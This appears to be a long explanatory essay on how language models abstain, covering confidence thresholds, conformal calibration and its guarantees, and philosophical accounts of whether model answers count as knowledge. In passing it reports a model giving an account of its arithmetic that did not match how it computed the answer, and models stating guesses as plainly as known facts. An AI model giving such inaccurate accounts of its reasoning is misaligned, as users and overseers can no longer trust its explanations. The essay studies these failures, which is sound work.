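If a model handles thresholds badly, other software can decide whether to show its answers. The model answers every question, a separate signal scores each answer, and the software releases only the answers that score above a threshold. Otherwise, the user sees "I don't know". Researchers call this selective prediction. Moon's external threshold on P(True) was one example. The score can also come from token probabilities, agreement between samples, or a probe.

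Two numbers describe the result: coverage and the error rate among the answers given, which researchers call risk. Suppose a model answers 499 questions and gets 349 right. Different thresholds might then give these results:

| Confidence threshold | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Coverage | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 150 | 6 | 31% | 3.8% |
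| **0.7** | 300 | 24 | 65% | 7.4% |
| **0.5** | 330 | 60 | 78% | 15.4% |
| **None** | 349 | 150 | 100% | 30.1% |

Each threshold corresponds to a point on the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against coverage. A signal that more reliably ranks right answers above wrong ones lowers the curve, so the system makes fewer errors at the same coverage.

Comparing two systems at different coverage can mislead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This doesn't show which abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

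### Comparison with trained abstention

Zhang, Wang and their co-authors compared thresholds set outside the model with trained abstention. They trained three open models with TruthRL's three-level reward and tested them on three sets of factual questions. They also took the same models without this training and withheld the least confident answers until each model answered the same share of questions as its trained version. When they measured confidence by token probability, an average of 59% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, the figure was 85%, about the same as the 84% for TruthRL's abstentions.

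TruthRL still had a lower error rate, because its training had also improved the answers. The researchers then trained models only to answer correctly and left abstention to a probe on the hidden states. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. But an outside threshold is much easier to adjust. TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained the models with different rewards for abstaining.

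### Conformal calibration

A threshold that works well on one sample of questions may do worse on the next, partly because it fits the accidents of the first sample. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, adds a margin for this and proves that the margin is large enough. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to language models. Their procedure limits the share of questions that receive a wrong answer to a chosen value α:

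1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, of the kind the system will receive.
2. Have the model answer them, and record each answer's confidence and whether it is right.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would release.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most α.
5. Release the answer to a new question only if its confidence reaches that threshold.

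With 499 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, (errors + 1) / 500 must be at most 0.05, so the threshold can let through at most 24 errors. In the example above, a threshold of 0.7 lets through exactly 24. If the next wrong answer has a confidence just below 0.7, the threshold can't go any lower, and the system answers 65% of the questions.

The extra 1 stands for the new question, which the rule counts as an error because nobody yet knows whether the model will get it right. If someone did know the correct answer, they could choose the lowest threshold that released at most 25 wrong answers across all 500 questions. The real threshold is at least as high as that one because it is set as if the new answer were wrong, and a higher threshold never releases more wrong answers. If the 500 questions are in random order, the new one is no more likely than any other to be among the 25 errors,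 so its chance of receiving a wrong answer is at most 25/500, or 5%.

The margin makes very small calibration sets useless. With 18 questions, even a threshold that releases no wrong answers has an error rate of 1/19 after the margin is added, which is above 5%, so the system would have to abstain every time.

#### What the guarantee covers

The theorem's guarantee, as presented in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is an average over both the calibration questions and the new question. The theorem assumes that these questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Random draws from one pool of questions meet this condition.

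The guarantee limits the average rate of wrong answers across all questions, not the chance that any one answer is wrong. An answer released at 71% confidence may be much more likely to be wrong than one released at 99%. Error rates can also differ by topic. If the system gave wrong answers to 1% of questions about famous people and 21% of questions about obscure ones, and one question in five concerned an obscure person, the average would still be 5%.

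The limit also may not hold for the particular threshold a developer ends up with. One random sample of 499 calibration questions could easily produce a threshold that lets through 4% in the long run, while another sample could produce one that lets through 6%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give a formula for the probable worst case, which in this example implies with 95% confidence that the long-run rate is at most about 10.3%. Developers who need to keep the rate to 5% with high confidence must use a stricter rule and accept more abstentions.

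The guarantee also depends on how the developers decide which answers are right. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their method on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere, and used a language model to compare each answer with the correct one. They found that this grader made four mistakes in a sample of 100. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one, which is as large as the stricter of the two limits they tested.

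### Limiting the error rate among answers given

A limit on wrong answers per question asked can still allow a high error rate among the answers users see. In the worked example, 24 wrong answers to 499 questions are within the 5% limit, but they make up 7.4% of the 324 answers given. A system that answered only 4% of questions and got them all wrong would also meet the limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* argues that the error rate among answers given is more useful, since users can already see whether the system has answered.

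The rule with the extra 1 cannot guarantee this second kind of limit. Its proof requires a quantity that never rises when the threshold rises. This is true of the number of wrong answers released, but not of the error rate among answers given. Suppose the model's most confident answer is wrong and its next nine are right. A threshold that releases all ten has an error rate of 10%, while a higher one that releases only the first has an error rate of 100%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the rule, proves that it can miss its limit by an arbitrary amount when the quantity can rise with the threshold.

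How far the threshold misses its target in practice depends on how much it changes when one calibration question is left out. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves a corrected guarantee based on this sensitivity. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% error limit, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy from just below the required 90% to slightly above it. The proof does not cover the error in estimating the correction, and a signal that ranks answers poorly may need a larger correction.

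#### A confidence bound on the error rate

Another approach is to choose a threshold only if the calibration data show, with high confidence, that its error rate is below the limit. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) count the released answers and the errors among them at each threshold, then compute an upper bound on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the limit, they choose the one with the highest coverage. If no threshold passes, the procedure reports that the limit is unattainable.

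This requires a wider margin than the conformal rule. Showing with 95% confidence that a single threshold fixed in advance keeps the error rate below 5% requires at least 59 released answers, even if none is wrong. With 324 released answers, at most nine could be wrong, so the threshold of 0.7 in the worked example would fail.

Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA. They measured uncertainty by semantic entropy from ten samples. They split each dataset in half 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing, and set limits from 5% to 25% on the error rate among answers given. With the tighter of their two bounds and a limit of 10%, the average error rate was between 7.1% and 9.2% for every model on both datasets.

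With the error limit set at 5%, many calibrations produced no acceptable threshold. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, only 14 of 100 produced one, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%, slightly above the limit. This is consistent with a guarantee that a bad threshold will rarely pass, because the average leaves out the 86 calibrations in which the system would have abstained on everything. But calibration samples that happen to contain few errors are the most likely to pass, so the thresholds they produce can be too lenient.

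The theorem also does not cover the version of the procedure used in the experiments. It divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of thresholds tested, since testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes. The experiments skip this division. Dong and Shinnou justify this with a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that method has to stop at the first failure, and their published algorithm continues to the end. The measured error rates are still good evidence that the procedure works on these datasets.

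#### Fixing the coverage instead

Xu and colleagues reverse the problem in their work on conformal abstention. The developer chooses what share of questions to answer, and the method sets the threshold that achieves it. It then calculates a lower bound on the share of answers that will be right. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the bound is:

accuracy among answers given ≥ (share of right answers kept / coverage) · overall accuracy

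Suppose a model would get 50% of questions right if it answered them all, and the system answers only 30% of the questions but keeps at least 45% of the right answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is then at least (0.45 / 0.30) · 0.50 = 75%.

The paper's experiments covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six datasets: two of open-ended questions, two of short-answer questions, and two that require reasoning. At coverage levels from 10% to 90%, an average of 75.0% of the answers given using the paper's signal were right, the best result among the signals compared. For Gemma-3-4B, the signal's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for perplexity alone.

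An average of 75% means one in four released answers was wrong, so the method does not make these small models reliable. The method's bound also treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy. The calibration accuracy is only an estimate, and if it is too high by chance, the bound will be too high.

### Why a weak signal costs coverage

Some limits are out of reach unless the system abstains often, however good the signal is. Suppose a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong, and the system answers a share *p* of them with an error rate of at most α. The wrong answers released make up at most α*p* of all questions, and those withheld at most 1 − *p*. Therefore μ ≤ α*p* + (1 − *p*), which gives:

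*p* ≤ (1 − μ) / (1 − α)

Kotte (2026) uses this formula in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* to check whether an error limit is realistic before any calibration. A model that is wrong 40% of the time can answer at most 63% of questions with a 5% error rate, and only if its signal ranks every right answer above every wrong one. With a weaker signal, the system must abstain more often, because removing wrong answers also removes right answers ranked among them.

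The next table compares this maximum with the coverage that Dong and Shinnou achieved. The averages include only calibrations that found a threshold.

| Model and dataset | Error rate without abstention | Highest possible coverage, 5% limit | Coverage achieved, 5% limit | Coverage achieved, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA** | 16.8% | 88% | 66% | 87% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA** | 27.1% | 77% | 39% | 61% |
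| **Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA** | 34.7% | 69% | 4% | 13% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA** | 11.5% | 93% | 72% | 94% |
| **Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA** | 16.3% | 88% | 24% | 52% |

On TriviaQA, a perfect signal would have allowed similar coverage for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but Llama's actual coverage was three times Qwen's. The margin for sampling error accounts for part of each model's shortfall. Both models had the same amount of calibration data, so most of the difference between them probably comes from how well semantic entropy ranked their answers.

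The TriviaQA figures may also be too favourable. Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity score with the reference answer was at least 0.6. Kotte required an exact match and found an average error rate of 44% on TriviaQA for five open models, including Qwen2.5-3B. Although exact matching rejects some right answers, a guarantee based on a loose similarity test can count wrong answers as right.

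Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the confidence signal because it compared signals using the same model and questions. With wrong answers limited to 10% of all questions asked and 3,200 calibration questions, Gemini Pro abstained on about 12% of the Temporal Sequences puzzles when its confidence score came from agreement between its answers, and on 22% when the score came from token probabilities. The share of wrong answers was almost the same. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two signals performed about equally.

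Kotte's broader test covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, signal and error limit, with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and limits from 5% to 20%. The best of three statistical bounds yielded an acceptable threshold in only 80 of them. Most of these successes came from extracting data into a fixed format, a task on which the models made few errors. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models were wrong about 80% of the time, so a 10% limit would require abstaining on at least 78% of questions. No threshold was acceptable on that dataset even with a 20% limit. Combining several signals never produced an acceptable threshold where each signal alone had failed.

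### When the questions change

All these guarantees no longer hold if new questions differ from the calibration questions in ways that matter. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting certified limits without stating the assumption of exchangeability. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) similarly tunes its thresholds on separate data but claims no formal guarantee, partly for this reason.

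In the worked example, 7.4% of the answers above the threshold were wrong. If users began asking about more obscure subjects and the model remained just as confident, coverage would stay at 65%. But if 20% of the released answers were wrong, 13% of all questions would receive a wrong answer, despite the 5% limit. Because the confidence scores would look the same, the developers would need new questions with known answers to detect the change.

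Kotte tested such changes by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another, for example from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases, and in the other two the system abstained on nearly everything. These were severe tests, since the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on every new dataset. In a milder test, which split datasets by publication date or source document, error rates still exceeded their limits in 15 of 25 cases.

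A system can check its error rate as it runs and abstain whenever it can't show that the rate is within the limit. A monitor of this kind stayed within the limit in all 16 cases, and where the limit was realistic, it still released 65–97% of outputs. However, it needed feedback on whether each output was right, including the ones it withheld. Kotte proves that with feedback only on released outputs, no method that ever releases one can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change. A public chatbot rarely gets even that much feedback, because most users don't report whether an answer was right.

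## Whether a model's answers can count as knowledge

A good threshold makes the answers a model gives more likely to be right, but a right answer may still be a lucky guess. Suppose someone asks a model for two birthdays. It answers 14 March for Albert Einstein, a date that appears in countless biographies, and 3 July for an obscure botanist whose birthday appears nowhere in its training data. If 3 July happens to be correct, both answers count as right in an accuracy score, but most philosophers would say that only the first could be knowledge. In a line from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, Marshall Swain writes that "lucky guesses do not constitute factual knowledge".

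The word also has a weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of someone asking how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The questioner may only want to find out how many would answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Benchmarks that equate knowledge with accuracy use the word in roughly this sense, which doesn't distinguish between the two birthdays.

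### Justified true belief

On the traditional analysis, a person S knows a claim *p* if and only if:

1. *p* is true,
2. S believes *p*, and
3. S is justified in believing *p*.

The first condition rules out hallucinations, and the third is meant to rule out lucky guesses. Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Some require evidence that the believer has in mind, while others accept any belief formed by a reliable method. The model's answer about the botanist's birthday is unjustified on both views, because the model has no evidence for 3 July and its method of picking a date usually gives a wrong one.

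In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that someone can meet all three conditions and still lack knowledge. Bertrand Russell had already described a similar case, in which someone reads the time at noon from a clock that stopped at midnight. A model could be in the same position if it searched the web for the botanist and opened a reliable page about a namesake who was also born on 3 July. It would have good evidence for its answer, but the answer would be right only by luck.

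Philosophers tried to repair the analysis by adding a fourth condition. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that this fails if the new condition still allows some justified beliefs to be false, because one can take such a belief and change the story so that it is true by luck. No analysis has won general acceptance, and Williamson holds that knowledge cannot be analysed at all. But a condition can still show why a guess falls short of knowledge.

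### Reliability, tracking and safety

Several theories replace justification with a relation between the belief and the truth. The table applies them to the two birthdays, treating the model's answer as its belief for now.

| Theory | What it requires besides a true belief | Einstein's birthday | The botanist's birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliabilism** (Alvin Goldman) | The belief comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs | Met | Not met |
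| **Tracking, first conditional** (Robert Nozick) | If *p* were false, S would not believe it | Met | Not met |
| **Tracking, second conditional** (Nozick) | If *p* were true, S would believe it | Met | Not met if the guesses vary |
| **Safety** (Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson) | S could not easily have been wrong in a similar case | Met | Not met |

Reliabilism makes it easy to attribute knowledge to creatures that cannot defend their beliefs. Fred Dretske wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things. But whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on how one describes the process that produced it. This is called the generality problem. A model that is right 95% of the time has a reliable process if that process is described as "answering questions", so even its lucky guess about the botanist counts as knowledge, but the guess fails if the process is described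 as "picking a date without recalling one". The second description is more useful for abstention because it separates recall from guessing.

Nozick's first conditional, known as sensitivity, separates the two cases more directly. If Einstein had been born on 15 March, his biographies would give that date, and so would a model trained on them. If the botanist had been born on another day, the model's answer would still have been 3 July. Kalai and colleagues' proof about facts missing from the training data also relies on the point that a model's output cannot depend on such facts.

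A model meets the second conditional if it would still give the right date in slightly different circumstances. A model that gives a new date on each attempt, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai's birthday, does not meet it. A model that says 3 July every time meets the second conditional but fails the first.

Sosa's version of safety reverses sensitivity by requiring that if S were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses an example from David Lewis to explain why the two conditions are not equivalent, though they look it. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too, since he might have gone because she was absent.

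On a narrow reading, the lucky guess meets Sosa's condition. The botanist's date of birth is fixed, so a model that says 3 July is right in any situation much like the actual one, although it could easily have given a different date. Duncan Pritchard, another defender of safety, suggests an extension that was intended for mathematical truths but also handles this case. It requires that the same method would not easily have led to a false belief about something else. The guess fails this requirement even if the model always says 3 July for this botanist, because the same method produces wrong dates for other obscure people.

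Repeated sampling gives a rough test of safety. For example, Calderon and colleagues sampled repeatedly and varied the phrasing of the question before counting a fact as known. A fuller test would also include similar questions about other people, since a model can repeat the same guess however the question is phrased.

### What abstention adds

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of a model's right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model recalls the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 60. It will get about 55 right, about 15 of them by luck. If it declines to answer those 60 instead, its accuracy falls to 40%, but none of its right answers is a guess.

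A model's tendency to decline can also help its answers meet the sensitivity condition. Suppose a model correctly says that a chemist won a prize. If she had not won, there would probably be no record linking her to the prize. A model that fills gaps with plausible claims might still say that she won, but one that declines when it finds no record would not, so its actual answer is sensitive to the truth.

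Guessing too often and abstaining too often violate different conditions for knowledge. A model that guesses when it lacks an answer violates sensitivity and safety. A model that often declines to give Einstein's birthday violates Nozick's second conditional, because it would not reliably give the date even though the date is true. Safety does not rule out over-abstention, because a belief can be safe even if the person might easily have formed no belief at all. For example, someone who sees an approaching car can have a safe belief about it even if she might easily have been watching a squirrel instead.

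Over-abstention also resembles a case that Colin Radford described in 1966. Albert, taking a history quiz, thinks he doesn't know when Queen Elizabeth I died. He correctly answers 1603 and gets most of the other questions right too. Radford argued that Albert knows the date without believing it, since he learned such facts and never forgot them. Critics reply either that Albert tacitly believes it or that he lacks the justification needed for knowledge. On Radford's view, a model that declines a question but reliably gives the right answer when pressed may know the answer, in which case its "I don't know" is false.

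### Objections to tracking theories

Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, partly because it allows people to know a fact without knowing what obviously follows from it. George's belief that he has hands is sensitive, since he would notice if he lost them. But if a demon had taken his hands and deceived him about it, he would still believe that no demon had done so. Under the sensitivity condition, George can therefore know that he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a demon. Keith DeRose calls such combinations abominable. Nozick accepted the result and denied that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, always knows the second.

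For a language model, the realistic counterpart of the demon is a convincing forgery. A model may read a date correctly from a genuine document, and give a different date if the document contained a different one, but it might also treat a forged document as genuine. Sensitivity to a document's contents is still useful, but developers have to test separately whether a model can detect forgeries.

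Sensitivity also cannot usefully test knowledge of necessary truths, because it depends on what a model would say if the truth were different, and 17 × 24 is 408 in every possible situation. This would be a serious gap in a theory of mathematical knowledge, but it does not affect tracking as a standard for abstention. That standard depends on what the model would do if it lacked access to the answer, and a model can be unable to multiply two numbers even though their product could not have been different.

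A third objection bears on how researchers test abstention. In an example of Goldman's, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, which look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. In Saul Kripke's version, the fakes are always green and real barns always red. Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive, because no fake could have produced it, but his belief that he sees a barn is not. It seems wrong that he could know he sees a red barn without knowing he sees a barn, when the colour means nothing to him.

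A test of abstention can mislead in the same way. If a model declined to answer only because Şenol and colleagues' documents contained the word "REDACTED", it would wrongly appear to track missing information.

Goldman's example is also a problem for reliabilism, since Henry's eyesight is reliable. A model that searches a web full of fabricated biographies and happens to open the one accurate page is in a similar position. If the fabrications are convincing enough, the model would be equally confident about any of the pages, so a confidence threshold can't remove this kind of luck.

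The safety condition gives the right result in the demon case and, with Pritchard's extension, for arithmetic. Its weakness is that nobody has said precisely which cases count as similar. Williamson accepts that one may have to decide whether someone knows before deciding whether a case is similar enough. Researchers testing a model can't work in that order, so they have to choose a range of cases in advance, and their results apply only to that range.

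### Whether a model believes its answers

All of these theories assume that the knower has beliefs. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, deny that language models have any. They define belief as a mental state in which one takes a claim to be true, and argue that a system built on statistical associations has no such states. They conclude that attributing human-like knowledge to it is a category mistake, and propose the word "knowledgeS" for what it produces, where the S stands for "simulated".

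Training a model to predict text does not rule out its answers counting as knowledge. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a fallacy to infer from a model's training objective that predicting tokens is all the model does. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans also form true beliefs. A model might likewise represent some claims as true because doing so helps it predict text. Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

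Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the representation mostly marks true claims as true on subjects where the model should be right.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "Einstein was born on 14 March" as true, it marks the negation as false and gives the same result when the sentence is rephrased.
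- **Uniformity:** one method of reading it works across subjects, such as birthdays and geography.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text. Changing the representation of Einstein's birthday should, for example, change what the model says about his star sign.

The methods Herrmann and Levinstein reviewed fell short of uniformity. One set of probes identified true statements with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 40–60% on a set of common facts when the statements included negations. Another study found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings. Herrmann and Levinstein regard these results as only weak evidence against uniformity, because the probes may be at fault and a better method could still find a belief-like representation.

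Under these conditions, the model's guess about the botanist may fail the belief condition as well. If the model gives 3 July in one conversation and 15 June in the next, or names a star sign that fits neither date, it has no stable representation of the birthday and so no belief about it.

Degrees of belief are even harder to measure. Millière and Buckner describe Keeling and Street's argument that none of the usual methods reliably reveals them. Stated confidence varies with the randomness of text generation, agreement between samples depends on settings such as temperature, and the probability of a string of tokens is not the probability that a claim is true. These problems are a good reason not to call such signals beliefs, but the signals can still be used for abstention, which only requires that they rank right answers above wrong ones.

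People who doubt that models have beliefs can still assess a model's outputs by treating talk of belief as a convenient fiction and replacing "believes" with "answers" in each condition above. Reliability, sensitivity and safety still distinguish the two birthdays, much as they would distinguish a working thermometer from one stuck at the right temperature. But this approach cannot distinguish a model that represents its answer as true from one that represents it as false but gives it anyway.

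### Definitions applied to language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions of knowledge to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how much they agreed with a statement of each definition.

| Definition | When a model knows a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
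|---|---|---|---|
| **True belief** | It is true, and the model also accepts all that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| **Justified true belief** | It is true, and the model is confident of it and has a justification that people can partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| **Knowledge as basic** | It is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
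| **Intellectual virtue** | It is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| **Prediction** | It is probably true and leads to other relevant claims that are probably true | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

None of the five definitions is a tracking or safety condition. Fierro and colleagues credit justified true belief to Nozick, but he defended sensitivity. The definition based on virtue comes closest to excluding lucky guesses. To apply it, they suggest looking inside a model to tell whether it is recalling a fact or guessing. A good signal for abstention has to detect the same difference.

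Fierro and colleagues illustrated the definitions with Llama-3-8B. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. They concluded that it did not know that platypuses are mammals under the strict true-belief definition, since its answers implied a contradiction. They concluded that it did know this under the prediction definition, because mammals generally don't lay eggs, and under justified true belief, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation. Such explanations may not reveal a model's actual grounds, however. The strict verdict seems too harsh, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is a normal thing to say about mammals in general, and many people who know what a platypus is would say it.

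When asked whether language models know things now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. When asked whether models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The groups were small, and the answers concern models from 2024 or earlier. The survey left out the requirement to accept everything that follows from a claim, so support for the true-belief definition may not extend to the strict version, which includes that requirement.

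Some of the disagreement may be about whether there is only one kind of knowledge. In the survey, 33% of philosophers and 44% of computer scientists thought that knowledge should have different definitions for humans and non-humans. In a related approach, the philosopher L. A. Paul suggests in *What Does a Large Language Model Know?* (2024) that a language model realises a certain type of mind with a certain type of knowledge, and explores how people can infer that this knowledge exists and how it relates to more ordinary human knowledge. Azzouni (2020) argues instead that knowledge can be attributed equally to children, animals and devices, and that the strict conditions philosophers impose hold only in special cases.

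Recognising a separate kind of knowledge for machines would avoid the category mistake that Krzanowski and Lipińska object to, but it would not settle which answers qualify. A criterion such as reliability or safety would still have to include the answer about Einstein's birthday and exclude the one about the botanist's.

### Asserting without knowing

Williamson has also argued, most fully in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), that knowledge is the norm of assertion, meaning that one should assert something only if one knows it. This would explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong even though both halves could be true. It would also explain why it is fair to ask "How do you know?" when someone has said only that it's raining.

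If the norm applies to language models, a model that states the botanist's birthday without hedging breaks it, even though the date is right. A benchmark that awards a point for that answer is rewarding an improper assertion. The norm permits a hedged claim, such as that the date is one of several possibilities, if the model knows that weaker claim. "I don't know" is also an assertion, so a model that does know the answer breaks the norm by saying it.

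A confidence threshold does not fully implement this norm. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Yet someone who hasn't seen the draw shouldn't say flatly that a friend's ticket lost, because they don't know that it did. People can properly state a date from memory even when the chance of error is higher. One explanation is that the raffle claim lacks sensitivity, meaning that the speaker would have said the ticket lost even if it had won. Raising the threshold makes errors rarer, but it doesn't ensure that each answer depends on the fact it states.

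Other philosophers consider the norm too strict. Someone who reads the time from Russell's stopped clock does not know that it is noon, but it seems unfair to criticise them for saying that it is. Defenders reply that a person can break a rule without being to blame. Jennifer Lackey gives another counterexample, in which a creationist teacher recognises that the evidence supports evolution and so tells her pupils that humans evolved. Lackey thinks the teacher speaks properly without believing what she says, and therefore without knowing it. Lackey proposes a weaker requirement, that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim.

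Lackey's norm would suit a system that may not have beliefs, and it would still forbid guessing the botanist's birthday, because the model has no evidence for the guess. But both norms apply to a model only if it makes assertions. If assertion requires intentions that a model lacks, the norms apply only to people, including a user who repeats the botanist's birthday as fact because the model stated it as plainly as Einstein's.

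## Whether a model has reasons for its answers

When asked "How do you know?", a language model can usually give a reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. It helps to ask separately whether there is a good reason to think the answer is true, whether the model's answer is based on that reason, and whether the model can cite it.

### Basing an answer on a reason

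In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence against a defendant but believes he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. She has a good reason for her belief, but the belief isn't based on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think a belief is justified only if it is based on a reason, though this alone is not enough.

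Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar gap in arithmetic. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, which is sound but played no part in producing the answer. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding.

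The table compares this case with three others, again treating a model's answer as its belief.

| Case | Is there a good reason? | Is the answer based on it? | Can the model cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading a date in a supplied document** | Yes | Yes, if a different date would have changed the answer | Yes |
| **Recalling Einstein's birthday** | Yes, in the training data | Yes, on some causal theories | Often not the original source |
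| **Adding 36 and 59, then describing carrying** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Guessing an obscure botanist's birthday** | No | No | No, though it may invent one |

Most theories of basing hold that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way, but it is hard to say which ways are right. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, someone is so startled to see Sylvia that he spills hot tea on his leg. Seeing her causes his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his reason for the belief. Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes. Roughly, a reason is a direct cause if intervening on it would change the belief while all other relevant causes stayed the same. By this test, the pain is a direct cause of the belief, but seeing Sylvia is not.

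McCain's account suits language models because researchers can carry out the interventions. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is, and found that it first activated features for Dallas being in Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Claude therefore based its original answer at least partly on Dallas being in Texas. The researchers caution that their method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so a successful intervention is stronger evidence that a model used a step than a failed search for the step is evidence that it didn't.

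*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a theory that, by contrast, counts a belief as based on a reason if the believer would tend to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. Under another theory, what a belief is based on depends on what the person would say to defend it if asked. By that standard, Claude's answer of 95 might be based on carrying the 1, because that is the method it describes. This second theory fits language models poorly because they can defend almost any answer.

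Keith Lehrer argued that a belief may not need to be caused by a good reason to count as knowledge. In his example, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument for the client's innocence and recognises that it is sound. But the crime is so horrible that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to see the client blamed, so only his faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since the lawyer holds the belief solely because of the cards.

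The dispute matters less to a user who can easily check the model's explanation. A user who follows the carrying method can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, and then has a good reason to believe it, however the model got the answer. Whether the model based its answer on the reasons it gave matters more when the user can't check the explanation and has to treat it as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

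### Access to one's grounds

Access internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to what justifies it. Hila (2024) defends a view of this kind in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*. Hila's standard is reflective knowledge, which requires a justified true belief and an awareness that the process behind it is reliable, and Hila concludes that language models do not meet it. For example, a person can accept that some infinities are larger than others because mathematicians say so, but can justify the claim only by understanding the proof.

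Hila grants that models may have what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process and does not require the knower to defend it. But in Hila's view, models lack access to the reasons their information is well founded. They pass on conclusions that people have already justified, and they reproduce errors in their training data just as readily. This description fits a model recalling a birthday better than one writing a new proof, whose steps nobody had established before.

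The usual reply is that people often can't give their reasons either. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still seem justified in believing it. Some philosophers say the belief is based on the forgotten reason that first caused it. On that view, a model's memory of Einstein's birthday could be based on the biographies in its training data, although the model cannot identify them.

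Hila accepts that people take most of their knowledge on trust, because nobody has time to check everything. An engineer relies on equations that others have proved, and a commuter relies on the engineer. But Hila thinks people who lack the original grounds for a belief have a duty to keep judging whether their sources are reliable.

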